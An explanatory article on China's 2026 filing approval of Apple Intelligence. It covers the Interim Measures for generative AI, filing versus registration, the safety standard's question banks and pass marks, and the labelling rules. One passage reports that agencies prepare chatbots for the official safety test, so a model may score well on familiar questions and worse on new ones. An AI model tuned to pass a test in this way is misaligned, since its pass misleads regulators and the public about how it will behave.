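# China's approval of Apple Intelligence in July 2026

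## Apple Intelligence and why it needed permission in China

On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a list of seven AI services for phones that had completed the filing Chinese law requires before a public launch. One was Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative AI features. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary had filed it for use on iPhones, with a filing date of 8 July. These were the first AI models tailored to smartphones that the CAC had cleared, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

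Apple announced the features in June 2024 and released the first of them outside mainland China that autumn with version 18.1 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. iPhone owners in mainland China were still waiting at the start of December 2026, when, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026), Apple confirmed that a first group of features would reach the Chinese public that month.

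### What the features do and where they run

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Apple has built it into the iPhone's existing apps instead of putting it all in one chatbot. The writing tools rewrite, proofread or summarise selected text. Other features condense emails and notifications, suggest replies, translate in real time and remove unwanted objects from photographs. A camera feature, visual intelligence, identifies the object or place in front of the lens. All of these are due in the first Chinese release, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). Users abroad also have Image Playground, which draws pictures, and Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. The Chinese release will lack Image Playground and the newer version of Genmoji, according to ChinaTechNews.com's October article *Apple Intelligence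 Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Siri, the voice assistant, can answer a question itself or pass it to another model.

The only iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence are the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and its successors, the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo.

The name Apple Intelligence now also covers Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that Apple presented at its developers' conference in June 2026 and that uses Google's Gemini models. The CAC's decision in July concerned the features of two years earlier, as the Apple commentator John Gruber pointed out in a comment quoted in *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (Tsai, 2026). *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026), published the same week, treated the decision as also settling the new Siri's regulatory problem in China, which was premature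 at best. By the end of October it was clear that the December release would leave out Siri AI.

Outside China, a request to the 2024 features can go to one of three places. The phone handles what it can with a model small enough to run on the device, which is quick and keeps the user's data there. Heavier work goes to Apple's own servers, which use a system called Private Cloud Compute, designed to process a request without keeping the data afterwards. For some questions, especially ones that need broad knowledge of the world, the phone offers to consult ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. *Apple Intelligence Approved in China via Alibaba's Qwen AI* (Park, 2026) describes the same arrangement, with ChatGPT used for the more complex tasks.

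Visual intelligence relies on another outside supplier, Google, for image search. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) listed this dependence among the problems Apple still had to solve in China after the filing.

### Why Apple could not simply switch it on

In March 2026 a software fault briefly let some iPhone and iPad owners in China download and activate Apple Intelligence, before Apple quickly fixed it. According to *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026), Apple said the fault had opened access to models it normally offers only in other regions, and that it was taking part in China's regulatory process for AI models. The episode is decent evidence that iPhones in China could at least install and start the foreign version. But Apple lacked permission to offer it and, for part of the design,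 a supplier it could use there.

Apple Intelligence needed permission because of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室) issued the measures in 2023 with the consent of six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August that year. They cover any service that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The definition doesn't mention where the model runs, so it covers models on a phone as well as those in a data centre.

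The Interim Measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. On that wording, Apple's own engineers in China could have tried the features without filing anything, but the company would have had to file before turning them on for customers.

Within this scope, the duty to file falls on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", an official phrase that roughly means the power to influence what people think or get them to act together. Apple Intelligence answers questions and composes text, functions that seem to fit this description better than tidying up emails does. Its presence on the July list indicates that the phrase covers phone assistants in practice.

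Even with a filing, the phone would have had no outside model to consult in mainland China, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and Google does not offer Gemini. Accounts differ on whether Apple was obliged to work with a Chinese partner or whether this was just the practical option. ChinaTechNews.com reported in October that Chinese restrictions on foreign AI technology obliged Apple to work with Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest internet companies. The journalist William Gallagher, in another passage that Tsai reproduces, made the weaker claim that the approval requirements are complex enough that American firms typically need a local partner. Being foreign did not in itself disqualify a company, since Samsung's Galaxy AI is on the same list.

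### The regulator, its Shanghai office and the industry ministry

The national CAC makes the final decision on a filing, but companies apply through their provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application up to it. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for businesses from the industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou, describes this process. Once a service passes, the CAC posts its filing number in a list on its website, which it updates from time to time. The CAC has also told providers to apply through their local cyberspace authorities, as China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported.

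Shanghai has the administrative rank of a province, so Apple's subsidiary there would have filed first with the Shanghai office of the CAC. Wallstreetcn described 8 July as the day Apple Intelligence *passed* its filing, which puts that date at the end of the official review. Apple must have submitted its papers to the Shanghai office earlier, but the July list does not include the submission date, so it is hard to tell how long the process took.

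The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was one of the six bodies that consented to the Interim Measures, but in Apple's case it mainly regulates the phones. A phone model needs a network access licence from the MIIT before it goes on sale in China, and a change to what is on the phone can involve the ministry again. In October 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the MIIT had granted Apple permits to add Alibaba's models to the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones. ChinaTechNews.com, which relayed the report, therefore called the July decision an "initial clearance". In July Techlicious, a consumer technology site, had wrongly described that decision as the last major hurdle.

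### Filing, registration and approval

English-language reports used several words for the same act on 15 July, which in Chinese is called *bei'an*, or filing. Caixin wrote of "regulatory approval". A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said Apple's service had been "registered" for use on iPhones. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) used "clears" in the headline and "registered" in the text.

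Apple completed a filing, and "registered" is the word most likely to mislead because Chinese regulators have a separate, lighter procedure, *dengji*, which naturally translates as "registration". It covers applications that directly use a model someone else has already filed, usually through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. For example, DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, has filed its service with the CAC, so a travel website that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek's model can register with its local cyberspace office instead of filing a model of its own.

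The CAC counts filings and registrations separately. By 30 June 2025, providers had filed 439 services with the CAC, and local offices had registered 233 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). MLex's headline uses "registers" to mean filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) uses the terms correctly, counting 48 new filings and 46 new registrations for January and February 2026. Readers comparing English reports therefore need to check which procedure each one means.

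The filing for generative AI is in effect an approval, because a provider can fail it and must pass it before opening the service to the public. *Bei'an* literally means putting something on record, and some Chinese filings are little more than that. For example, the Guangzhou guide also covers an older filing for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or products a user sees. Providers of those services have until ten working days after launch to submit their details.

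The newspapers' word is fair in that sense, but it does not cover everything Apple needed. A filing does not replace the MIIT's licence for the phone, and the CAC's announcement gave no launch date.

### What the Chinese market is worth to Apple

Apple's sales in Greater China rose 21% to $17.54 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 September 2026 (Xinhua, *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4*, 2026). The region brought in about 15% of Apple's worldwide revenue of $114.5 billion (Apple, 2026), behind only the Americas and Europe. The Greater China figure somewhat overstates the sales that depended on a CAC filing, because it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

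Sales figures give little evidence that the missing AI features cost Apple much in China. Greater China revenue rose 38%, to $25.53 billion, in the last quarter of 2025 (Song, *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound*). It grew 28% over the financial year to September 2026, ending two years of decline (智东西, *中国市场卖爆了，苹果年净利8800亿！新CEO回应iPhone Duo裂屏*, 2026). Apple achieved this growth without offering Apple Intelligence in mainland China, though sales might have grown faster with it. The September quarter fell more than $1 billion short of estimates, and a Chinese industry analyst told Ma and Wang, in *Apple’s China revenue jumps 21% to record high* (2026), that a sharper AI strategy could help.

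Apple's stronger commercial reason for wanting the features is competition. Chinese phone makers had been selling handsets with AI assistants, photo tools and writing tools while Apple waited for approval. Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, the companies an iPhone buyer in China is most likely to consider instead, all appear beside Apple on the July list. In the third quarter of 2026, Huawei led smartphone shipments in China with 21.1%, Apple had 17.8%, and Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi had between 13% and 16% each, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026).

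The overall market shrank by 15.4% from a year earlier, as more expensive memory chips pushed up prices. Apple's shipments fell by only 4.3%, so its share rose by two percentage points. Huawei was the only one of the six largest makers to increase its shipments, which grew by 17.3%.

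## The filing rule for generative AI services

Apple filed under the same rule as its Chinese rivals, the 24-article Interim Measures. The measures specify who must file and what providers are responsible for, but leave nearly all of the procedure to the CAC. They also don't make clear whether a model that runs wholly on a phone counts as a service to the public.

### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 22 defines as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The definition therefore covers both a developer that offers the public a service through such an interface and a business that builds someone else's model into its own product. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary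 filed Apple Intelligence and is its provider, regardless of who trained the underlying models.

The draft that the CAC released for comment in April 2023 lacked the exemption for research and internal use. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun in *平衡与发展*, thought its later addition greatly reduced the burden on companies still building their models.

### What the provider answers for

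Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. If the iPhone's writing tools generate a banned sentence, Apple is responsible for it, even though a user asked for the text. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. It also requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. The safety standard sets pass-or-fail tests for these broad requirements.

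Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider discovers a user breaking the law with the service, it must act against that user, for example by limiting functions or ending the service, and keep the records. Article 11 bars the provider from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user.

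A company that runs its model on a server can log and filter requests and answers. When the model runs on the phone, Apple normally sees neither, so it will seldom discover a problem. This doesn't appear to breach Article 14, which applies once a provider discovers a problem and contains no general duty to monitor. But it makes regulators more dependent on how the model behaves before launch, which may be one reason for them to want a full filing from on-device services.

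Article 7 requires lawful sources for the training data and for the underlying model. The China chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this as a supply chain obligation. Article 19 requires a provider to explain to inspectors, on request, where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. These duties are awkward for a phone maker that takes a model from a supplier, because the supplier has most of the information.

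Apple also has to give users a way to complain (Article 15) and take steps against over-reliance by minors (Article 10). A newer set of rules on AI companions probably doesn't apply to Apple Intelligence. Those rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the same day as the CAC's phone list. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), they cover services built on sustained emotional interaction and exclude ordinary question-answering and work assistants.

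### What the rules ask of a foreign company

Under Article 20, if a service that reaches China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. Blocking works well against a foreign website but would do little about a model already stored on a phone.

Apple filed through a company in Shanghai, so Article 23 is the more relevant provision. Under it, foreign investment in generative AI must comply with foreign investment laws, and providers must obtain any permits that other laws require. The article itself sets no ownership limit.

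Neither article bars a foreign company from filing or requires it to find a Chinese partner. The Interim Measures therefore do not support ChinaTechNews.com's account that Apple was obliged to work with Alibaba and Baidu. Such an obligation could still have come from another law or from what officials told Apple during the review. William Gallagher's weaker claim that Apple needed a partner in practice fits the text better.

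### From application to published list

Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the older 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, called these the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

The July list records a different filing, that of the generative AI service itself. The CAC bases this filing on the Interim Measures, but none of their 24 articles describes it. It seems to have grown out of the security assessment. In the China chapter of the Chambers guide, Yin, Deng and colleagues call the result "dual filing": a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. The second filing only starts at the provincial office, since the CAC describes services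 in its notices as completing it at national level.

The Interim Measures do not list the documents an applicant must file. In practice, an applicant submits a form along with a report on its own security assessment, the service agreement for users, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Most of these are based on provisions in the Measures. For example, Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, and Article 9 requires an agreement with registered users.

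The provincial office, Shanghai's in Apple's case, checks the documents and tests the service by asking it questions. It can require the applicant to fix anything that fails. The national CAC then reviews the application itself and decides.

The CAC (国家网信办) notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, requires AI products already on the market to display the name of the model they use and the filing or registration number. The number must appear in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

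The provider also has to update its filing when the service changes. Apple's filing was extended to iPads and laptops in November 2026, according to a related headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). That suggests the CAC clears a service only for the types of device named in its filing.

The only legal time limits apply to algorithm filings. The 2022 provisions give providers ten working days to file an algorithm and the regulator thirty working days to process a complete application. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the provincial review, the tests, the national decision or the publication of the list. An application could take two months or two years without any office missing a deadline, so a long wait is weak evidence that someone was deliberately delaying Apple.

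### Why Apple filed and did not just register

Registration, the lighter route, is open to applications that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means", according to the CAC's notice of 20 November. AppInChina, a firm that sells help with the process, says in its guide *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* that the choice between filing and registration depends mainly on who controls and operates the model.

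Apple had some case for registration. Its partner Alibaba was on the CAC's first consolidated list of filed services, which had 117 entries. The phrase "other means" is loose enough to stretch to a filed model that a phone maker copies onto its handsets.

In practice, though, only Apple operates a model once it is on an iPhone. Apple decides which version the phone holds, which instructions it runs under and when an update replaces it. A model small enough for a phone is also usually a compressed or retrained form of the one in the data centre and may refuse different requests, so the regulator can't assume that its earlier review of the larger model covers the smaller one.

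The other phone makers provide better evidence. Vivo and Oppo both had models on that first consolidated list, and both filed again for phones in July 2026. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists Nubia's entry as the "Doubao phone model", and Doubao is the model family of ByteDance, which was also on the first list. If reusing a filed model were enough for registration, these three would have been obvious candidates. The CAC appears to want a full filing for an on-device service whether the phone maker built the model, adapted one or took it from a supplier. Apple's choice of route is therefore weak evidence of whose model it uses.

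This reasoning covers only the part that runs on the phone. A feature that sends the user's request to a Chinese partner's servers is much closer to "directly calling" a filed model, and registering it with the Shanghai office seems the natural route.

### Is a model on a phone a service to the public?

An on-device model is arguably not a service. The customer buys a phone and runs the software on its chip. Apple need not be involved in any given request, and the text the model produces may never leave the device. Several duties in the Interim Measures seem to be written for a provider that delivers its service over a network. Article 13 requires "safe, stable, and sustained services", and Article 14 refers to stopping the transmission of illegal content. Even Article 17 refers providers to rules written for internet information services.

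The opposing argument is based on Article 2, which applies according to what the public receives. Someone who asks an iPhone to write a letter gets generated text, just as they would from a website. The official questions and answers on the Interim Measures (2023) add no condition about servers or networks either. Apple also keeps choosing and updating the model after the sale, which looks more like a service than a one-off sale of goods.

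An exemption would also have been easy to exploit. A company could have avoided the filing by shipping its model to users' devices instead of hosting it, an option that becomes more attractive as small models improve. The Merits & Tree monthly describes one small model, MiniCPM5-1B from the Chinese start-up ModelBest, which has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It scored 17.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, ahead of several larger open models. ModelBest announced on 15 July that models from the same family would go into several Samsung flagship phones.

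The second argument seems stronger, and the CAC has in effect adopted it. Its notices now list "on-device generative AI services for phones" as a separate category under the Interim Measures. The first seven such services completed the filing in July, and three more did so in September and October.

The CAC's view before July 2026 is less clear. Chinese makers' AI phones were already on sale, yet the July clearances were the first of their kind. The regulator may have considered the general filings of companies like Vivo and Oppo sufficient for their phones. If so, the gap in the rules hurt Apple, which had no general filing, more than it hurt those companies.

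### How many services have filed

By December 2023, 64 services had completed the filing, according to a CAC report that Cui (2025) cites. Two years later, more than 700 had done so, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | Cui |
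| December 2024 | 302 | – | Cui |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| 25 December 2025 | over 700 | – | Xinhua |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

The CAC added filings faster as 2026 went on, with 48 in January and February, 72 in March and April (according to Digital Policy Alert), and 120 in May and June. By the end of June, 988 services had passed, and Apple's was not among them. The lack of a settled approach to phones and problems particular to Apple are more plausible causes of its wait than a general backlog, which can't explain much of the delay given how many other applicants got through.

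The CAC announced July's seven phone services separately, but it includes them in these ordinary totals. Digital Policy Alert lists a notice of 124 new filings on 14 September, and the November notice lists 133 for September and October. Adding both to 988 gives 1,245, the CAC's own total, so the 124 must already include the seven phone services.

Registrations nearly doubled between the end of February and the end of October, while filings rose by 56%. Most newcomers may have no reason to train their own model when they can build on one that has already passed. The Shanghai office, Apple's local regulator, had 211 services on its completed list by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026). TechNode calls them registrations, which may mean either procedure.

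### Penalties and the 2026 campaign

A company that skips the filing faces fairly mild penalties under the Interim Measures themselves. Article 21 refers first to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information, and fines are still possible under these. Where those laws don't cover the violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted that the final version dropped the draft's own fines and its power to end a service permanently.

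App stores can do more immediate damage. According to Xie and Zhao, on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. They do not name the operator, but press reports at the time identified it as Apple. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits China requires for "deep synthesis", the official term for AI that generates or alters text, images and sound. Apple was thus enforcing Chinese AI rules against other companies almost three years before its own service completed a filing.

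In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications, part of the long-running Qinglang ("clear and bright") series. Failure to file or register a model came first among the targets of the opening stage, according to 新京报's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The other targets included weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and deliberate poisoning of training data. By 6 July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products, but the CAC did not say how many of these cases involved failure to file.

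The campaign also involved the companies that distribute apps. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store, so one of Apple's main rivals now helps enforce the filing rule. The CAC published these results two days before the filing date of Apple Intelligence. Nothing links the two events, but launching without a filing would have been especially risky that summer.

The second stage moved on to content, such as false information, impersonation and material harmful to children. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported that this stage had led to action against more than 2,400 websites and apps by 2 September. The CAC's examples included platforms whose AI agents produced pornographic text in conversation. The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for services that refused to correct such faults.

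## The content tests and labelling rules

The Interim Measures ban whole classes of content but give no way of measuring whether a model produces them. The measurements are in the safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the full standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard's named drafters include Baidu, the phone maker Oppo, and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, but not Apple.

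### The 31 risks

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of the "socialist core values", has eight entries, from subversion to false information, and closely follows the content bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The next three groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations (such as leaking trade secrets) and seven violations of individual rights (such as defamation). The last two risks, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in fields like medicine and finance.

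The 17 risks in the first two groups have the largest quotas of test questions and are the only ones that the keyword library and the refusal test have to cover.

### Checks on the training data

A provider has to check a random sample from each data source before collecting from it. A source can be as small as one web domain. If more than 5% of the content shows any of the first 29 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider checks each source again after collection and may not train on any that fail.

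This 5% limit probably excludes a lot of foreign journalism. A news site that often criticises the Chinese government could exceed it without publishing anything violent or obscene. The standard allows foreign data if the provider combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it doesn't specify a ratio.

The provider then filters the remaining data. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

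Other checks cover copyright and personal information. The provider needs consent from people whose personal information is in the data, or another legal basis for using it, and separate consent for sensitive information. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and frequent model releases among Chinese AI companies. The consent rule seems hard to enforce, since a provider can't realistically ask everyone named in billions of web pages.

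### The keyword library and the question banks

The provider also has to build four sets of test material: a keyword library for filtering data and answers, and three question banks for testing the model.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 terms | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly | – |
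| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of the first 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software, at least 90% safe in each |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the first 17 risks | Monthly | 300 questions, at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | – | 300 questions, at most 5% refused |

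The quotas add up to 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 general questions, and the provider chooses the rest.

The 13 topics that a model must not refuse include China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question, and has to answer ordinary questions about the Chinese state in a way that assessors accept. The standard contains no sample questions, so the provider has to decide, for example, which questions about 1989 belong in which question bank.

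The question banks must cover every language that the service supports. This matters because a model's political answers can vary with the language, so a model tuned only on Chinese questions could fail in English. According to Fortune (2026), researchers found that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Companies seem to prepare far more questions than these minimums. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes the passage. The figures come from unnamed sources and predate the current standard, but the written minimums were the same then.

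### How much margin a model needs

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 general questions, the smallest sample the standard allows, and needs 900 safe answers. If the model is safe 92% of the time and its answers are independent, it will give 920 safe answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08), or about 8.6. The pass mark is more than two standard deviations below the average, so the model passes in about 99% of attempts.

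A model that is safe 88% of the time averages 880 safe answers out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10.3. It passes only about 3% of the time.

| How often the model is safe | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |
| 93% | over 99.9% |

A model tuned to exactly 90% has little better than an even chance of passing this test, so a developer has good reason to reach 92% or 93% before submitting it. Further safety work would barely improve the chance of passing.

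The independence assumption is a simplification. If the provider draws the 1,000 questions from a fixed bank of 2,000 and the model always answers a given question the same way, luck matters less, and the 88% model's chance of passing drops to about 0.4%. The provincial office's own questions are less predictable because they may concentrate on a topic the model handles badly, which is a reason for a wider margin than the table suggests.

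The refusal tests limit how far caution alone can help, because more caution improves the score on questions the model must refuse but tends to worsen it on those it must answer. The model can make at most 15 mistakes on each set of 300 questions. A model that behaves correctly 97% of the time passes one of these tests in about 98% of attempts, while one at 93% passes in about 10%. Developers have to teach the model which questions to refuse, which takes more work than making it refuse more often.

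The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A provider can't reach it by adding a keyword filter to a model tuned for another country. Apple's on-device model therefore needed tuning for Chinese rules, whichever company supplied the filter.

The provider writes the question banks and can run the assessment itself, which is an obvious weakness. The provincial office's questions are the main safeguard against an easy test. Companies also pay agencies to prepare their chatbots for the official test, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report. A chatbot prepared this way may do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones, so a pass is only moderate evidence of how it will behave with the public.

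### Legal force and the version that applied to Apple

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, while a plain GB standard is mandatory. Of the numbers above, only the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit on data sources appear in the main text. The rest are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

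A company that wants to pass the filing can hardly ignore any of the standard's requirements. The standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, registration and testing, and China Briefing notes that recommended standards in China often turn into obligations. Its non-binding status mainly gives officials discretion to overlook a shortfall or, as the reported 20,000 questions suggest, to expect much more than the text requires.

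Two versions of the safety requirements applied while Apple waited for approval. When Apple announced its features in June 2024, the version in force was TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee had issued that February. Providers had to assess themselves against it and submit the report when filing (AGORA's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The current standard replaced it on 1 November 2025. Apple's filing date came eight months later, so the service almost certainly had to meet the newer text, even if Apple prepared its first papers under the older one.

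The required sizes of the keyword library and question banks did not change, but several rules did. TC260-003 required a provider building on another company's foundation model to choose one that had already completed a filing. A Chinese service therefore could not be built on an unfiled model from OpenAI or Google, though the rule did not stop Apple from using its own model. The 2025 standard dropped this requirement, along with a ban on training with information that China blocks.

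The change most relevant to Apple is a new section on models that run on a device. TC260-003 had no separate rules for them in its chapters on models and safeguards. Until the new standard appeared in 2025, a provincial office reviewing an AI model on a phone had no published requirements written specifically for on-device models. This fits the timing of the first phone clearances in July 2026, though it doesn't prove that the lack of requirements delayed them.

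### Labels on rewritten text and edited photos

Since 1 September 2025 providers have also had to label what their AI produces. The rules are in the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, translated by AGORA), which the CAC issued with three other bodies, and in the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 (translated by Geopolitechs). Providers must submit their labelling materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment, so Apple had to settle its labels before the features could launch.

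The rules set out two kinds of label. A visible label tells people that AI produced the content. It is compulsory where the public might otherwise be confused, a condition that comes from China's earlier rules on deep synthesis, according to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. A hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a photo or document. It records that AI generated the content, which company provided the service and a reference number. The requirement to add a hidden label does not depend on whether the public might be confused.

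For text, the visible label can be a phrase such as "AI-generated" or a small raised "AI", placed at the beginning, middle or end. The provider can instead keep a notice on the screen next to the text. If users can download, copy or export the result, the exported file must also contain a visible label.

The standard is hard to apply to an iPhone's writing tools. Its examples include services that imitate a person in generating or editing text, which describes rewriting a whole email but hardly describes correcting two commas. A notice in the writing panel would probably be enough while the user looks at the suggestion. Labelling is harder once the suggested text is in the email, because few people want an "AI-generated" label at the end of their messages.

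Under Article 9 of the labelling measures, a provider may supply an unlabelled version at the user's request if the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This is easier on a server than on a phone, where Apple would have to store the log on the user's device or start collecting records it otherwise would not have.

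The visible label on an image must be at an edge or in a corner, with lettering at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. On a photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, that is about 151 pixels, large enough to spoil many pictures. Image generators clearly need such a label. It is less clear whether a tool that removes objects from photos does, because the standard's catch-all example refers to services that generate or "significantly alter" content. The same tool can erase a litter bin from a beach, which seems harmless, or a person from a picture of a meeting, which could mislead people, so the cautious choice for Apple is to label every edit.

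The metadata label probably applies to both edits, since the software fills the gap with generated pixels. Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for this label and put a notice beside any post that has it. A retouched holiday photo could therefore appear on social media marked as AI-generated even if the picture has no visible label.

Spoken answers need labels as well. A voice assistant can announce that AI is speaking, play the rhythm short-long-short-short (Morse code for "AI") or show a notice on the screen. The announcement or rhythm can come at the start or end of each round of conversation. On a phone, the on-screen notice would probably annoy users least.

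App stores, including Apple's, must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check the labelling materials of those that do.

Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* reports that the CAC justified labelling by citing false information and disruption of the online environment. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that the head of the CAC's technology bureau later said labelling had spread quickly and noticeably reduced the scope for disinformation. This is the regulator's view of its own policy and is weak evidence without independent measurements.

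### Do the rules on human-like AI cover a voice assistant?

The rules on human-like interaction that took effect on 15 July 2026 probably do not apply to Siri in the first Chinese release. Under Article 2, they apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as typical examples.

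A voice assistant may sound human, with a name and a pleasant manner, but the definition also requires a lasting emotional relationship. Setting an alarm or answering a question about the weather does not involve one.

According to a Japanese translation by City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm, the rules exclude question-answering and work assistants only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. An assistant's status therefore depends on what it does, whatever the company calls it. If Apple designed Siri to remember users' troubles and comfort them day after day, the rules could cover that feature. One user confiding in an ordinary assistant probably wouldn't change its status, because Article 2 describes the service that the company provides.

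Crossing the line would place a considerable burden on Apple, which would have to submit a safety assessment to the Shanghai office before adding the feature. It would also have to identify minors and give them a restricted mode, remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user showed clear signs of being suicidal. A violation that harms someone's life or health can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for Apple, but an order to stop the service would matter more.

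*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) says the rules respond to growing risks from such services. The main risk is emotional dependence, which has little to do with Apple Intelligence features such as notification summaries.

### What is harder on a phone

A filter on a phone has to work without a connection and share memory and battery with the model it checks, whereas a provider filtering on a server can use large classification models and change them within minutes.

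The standard's section on devices sets a simpler requirement, a security module on the phone that reviews generated content using keyword lists or similar technology. Keyword lists need so little computing power that they can run on any device, but they are crude. They block a school essay about terrorism along with terrorist propaganda, and users can often get around them with a misspelling. Content safety therefore depends more on the model's tuning, which is harder to change after the phone is sold.

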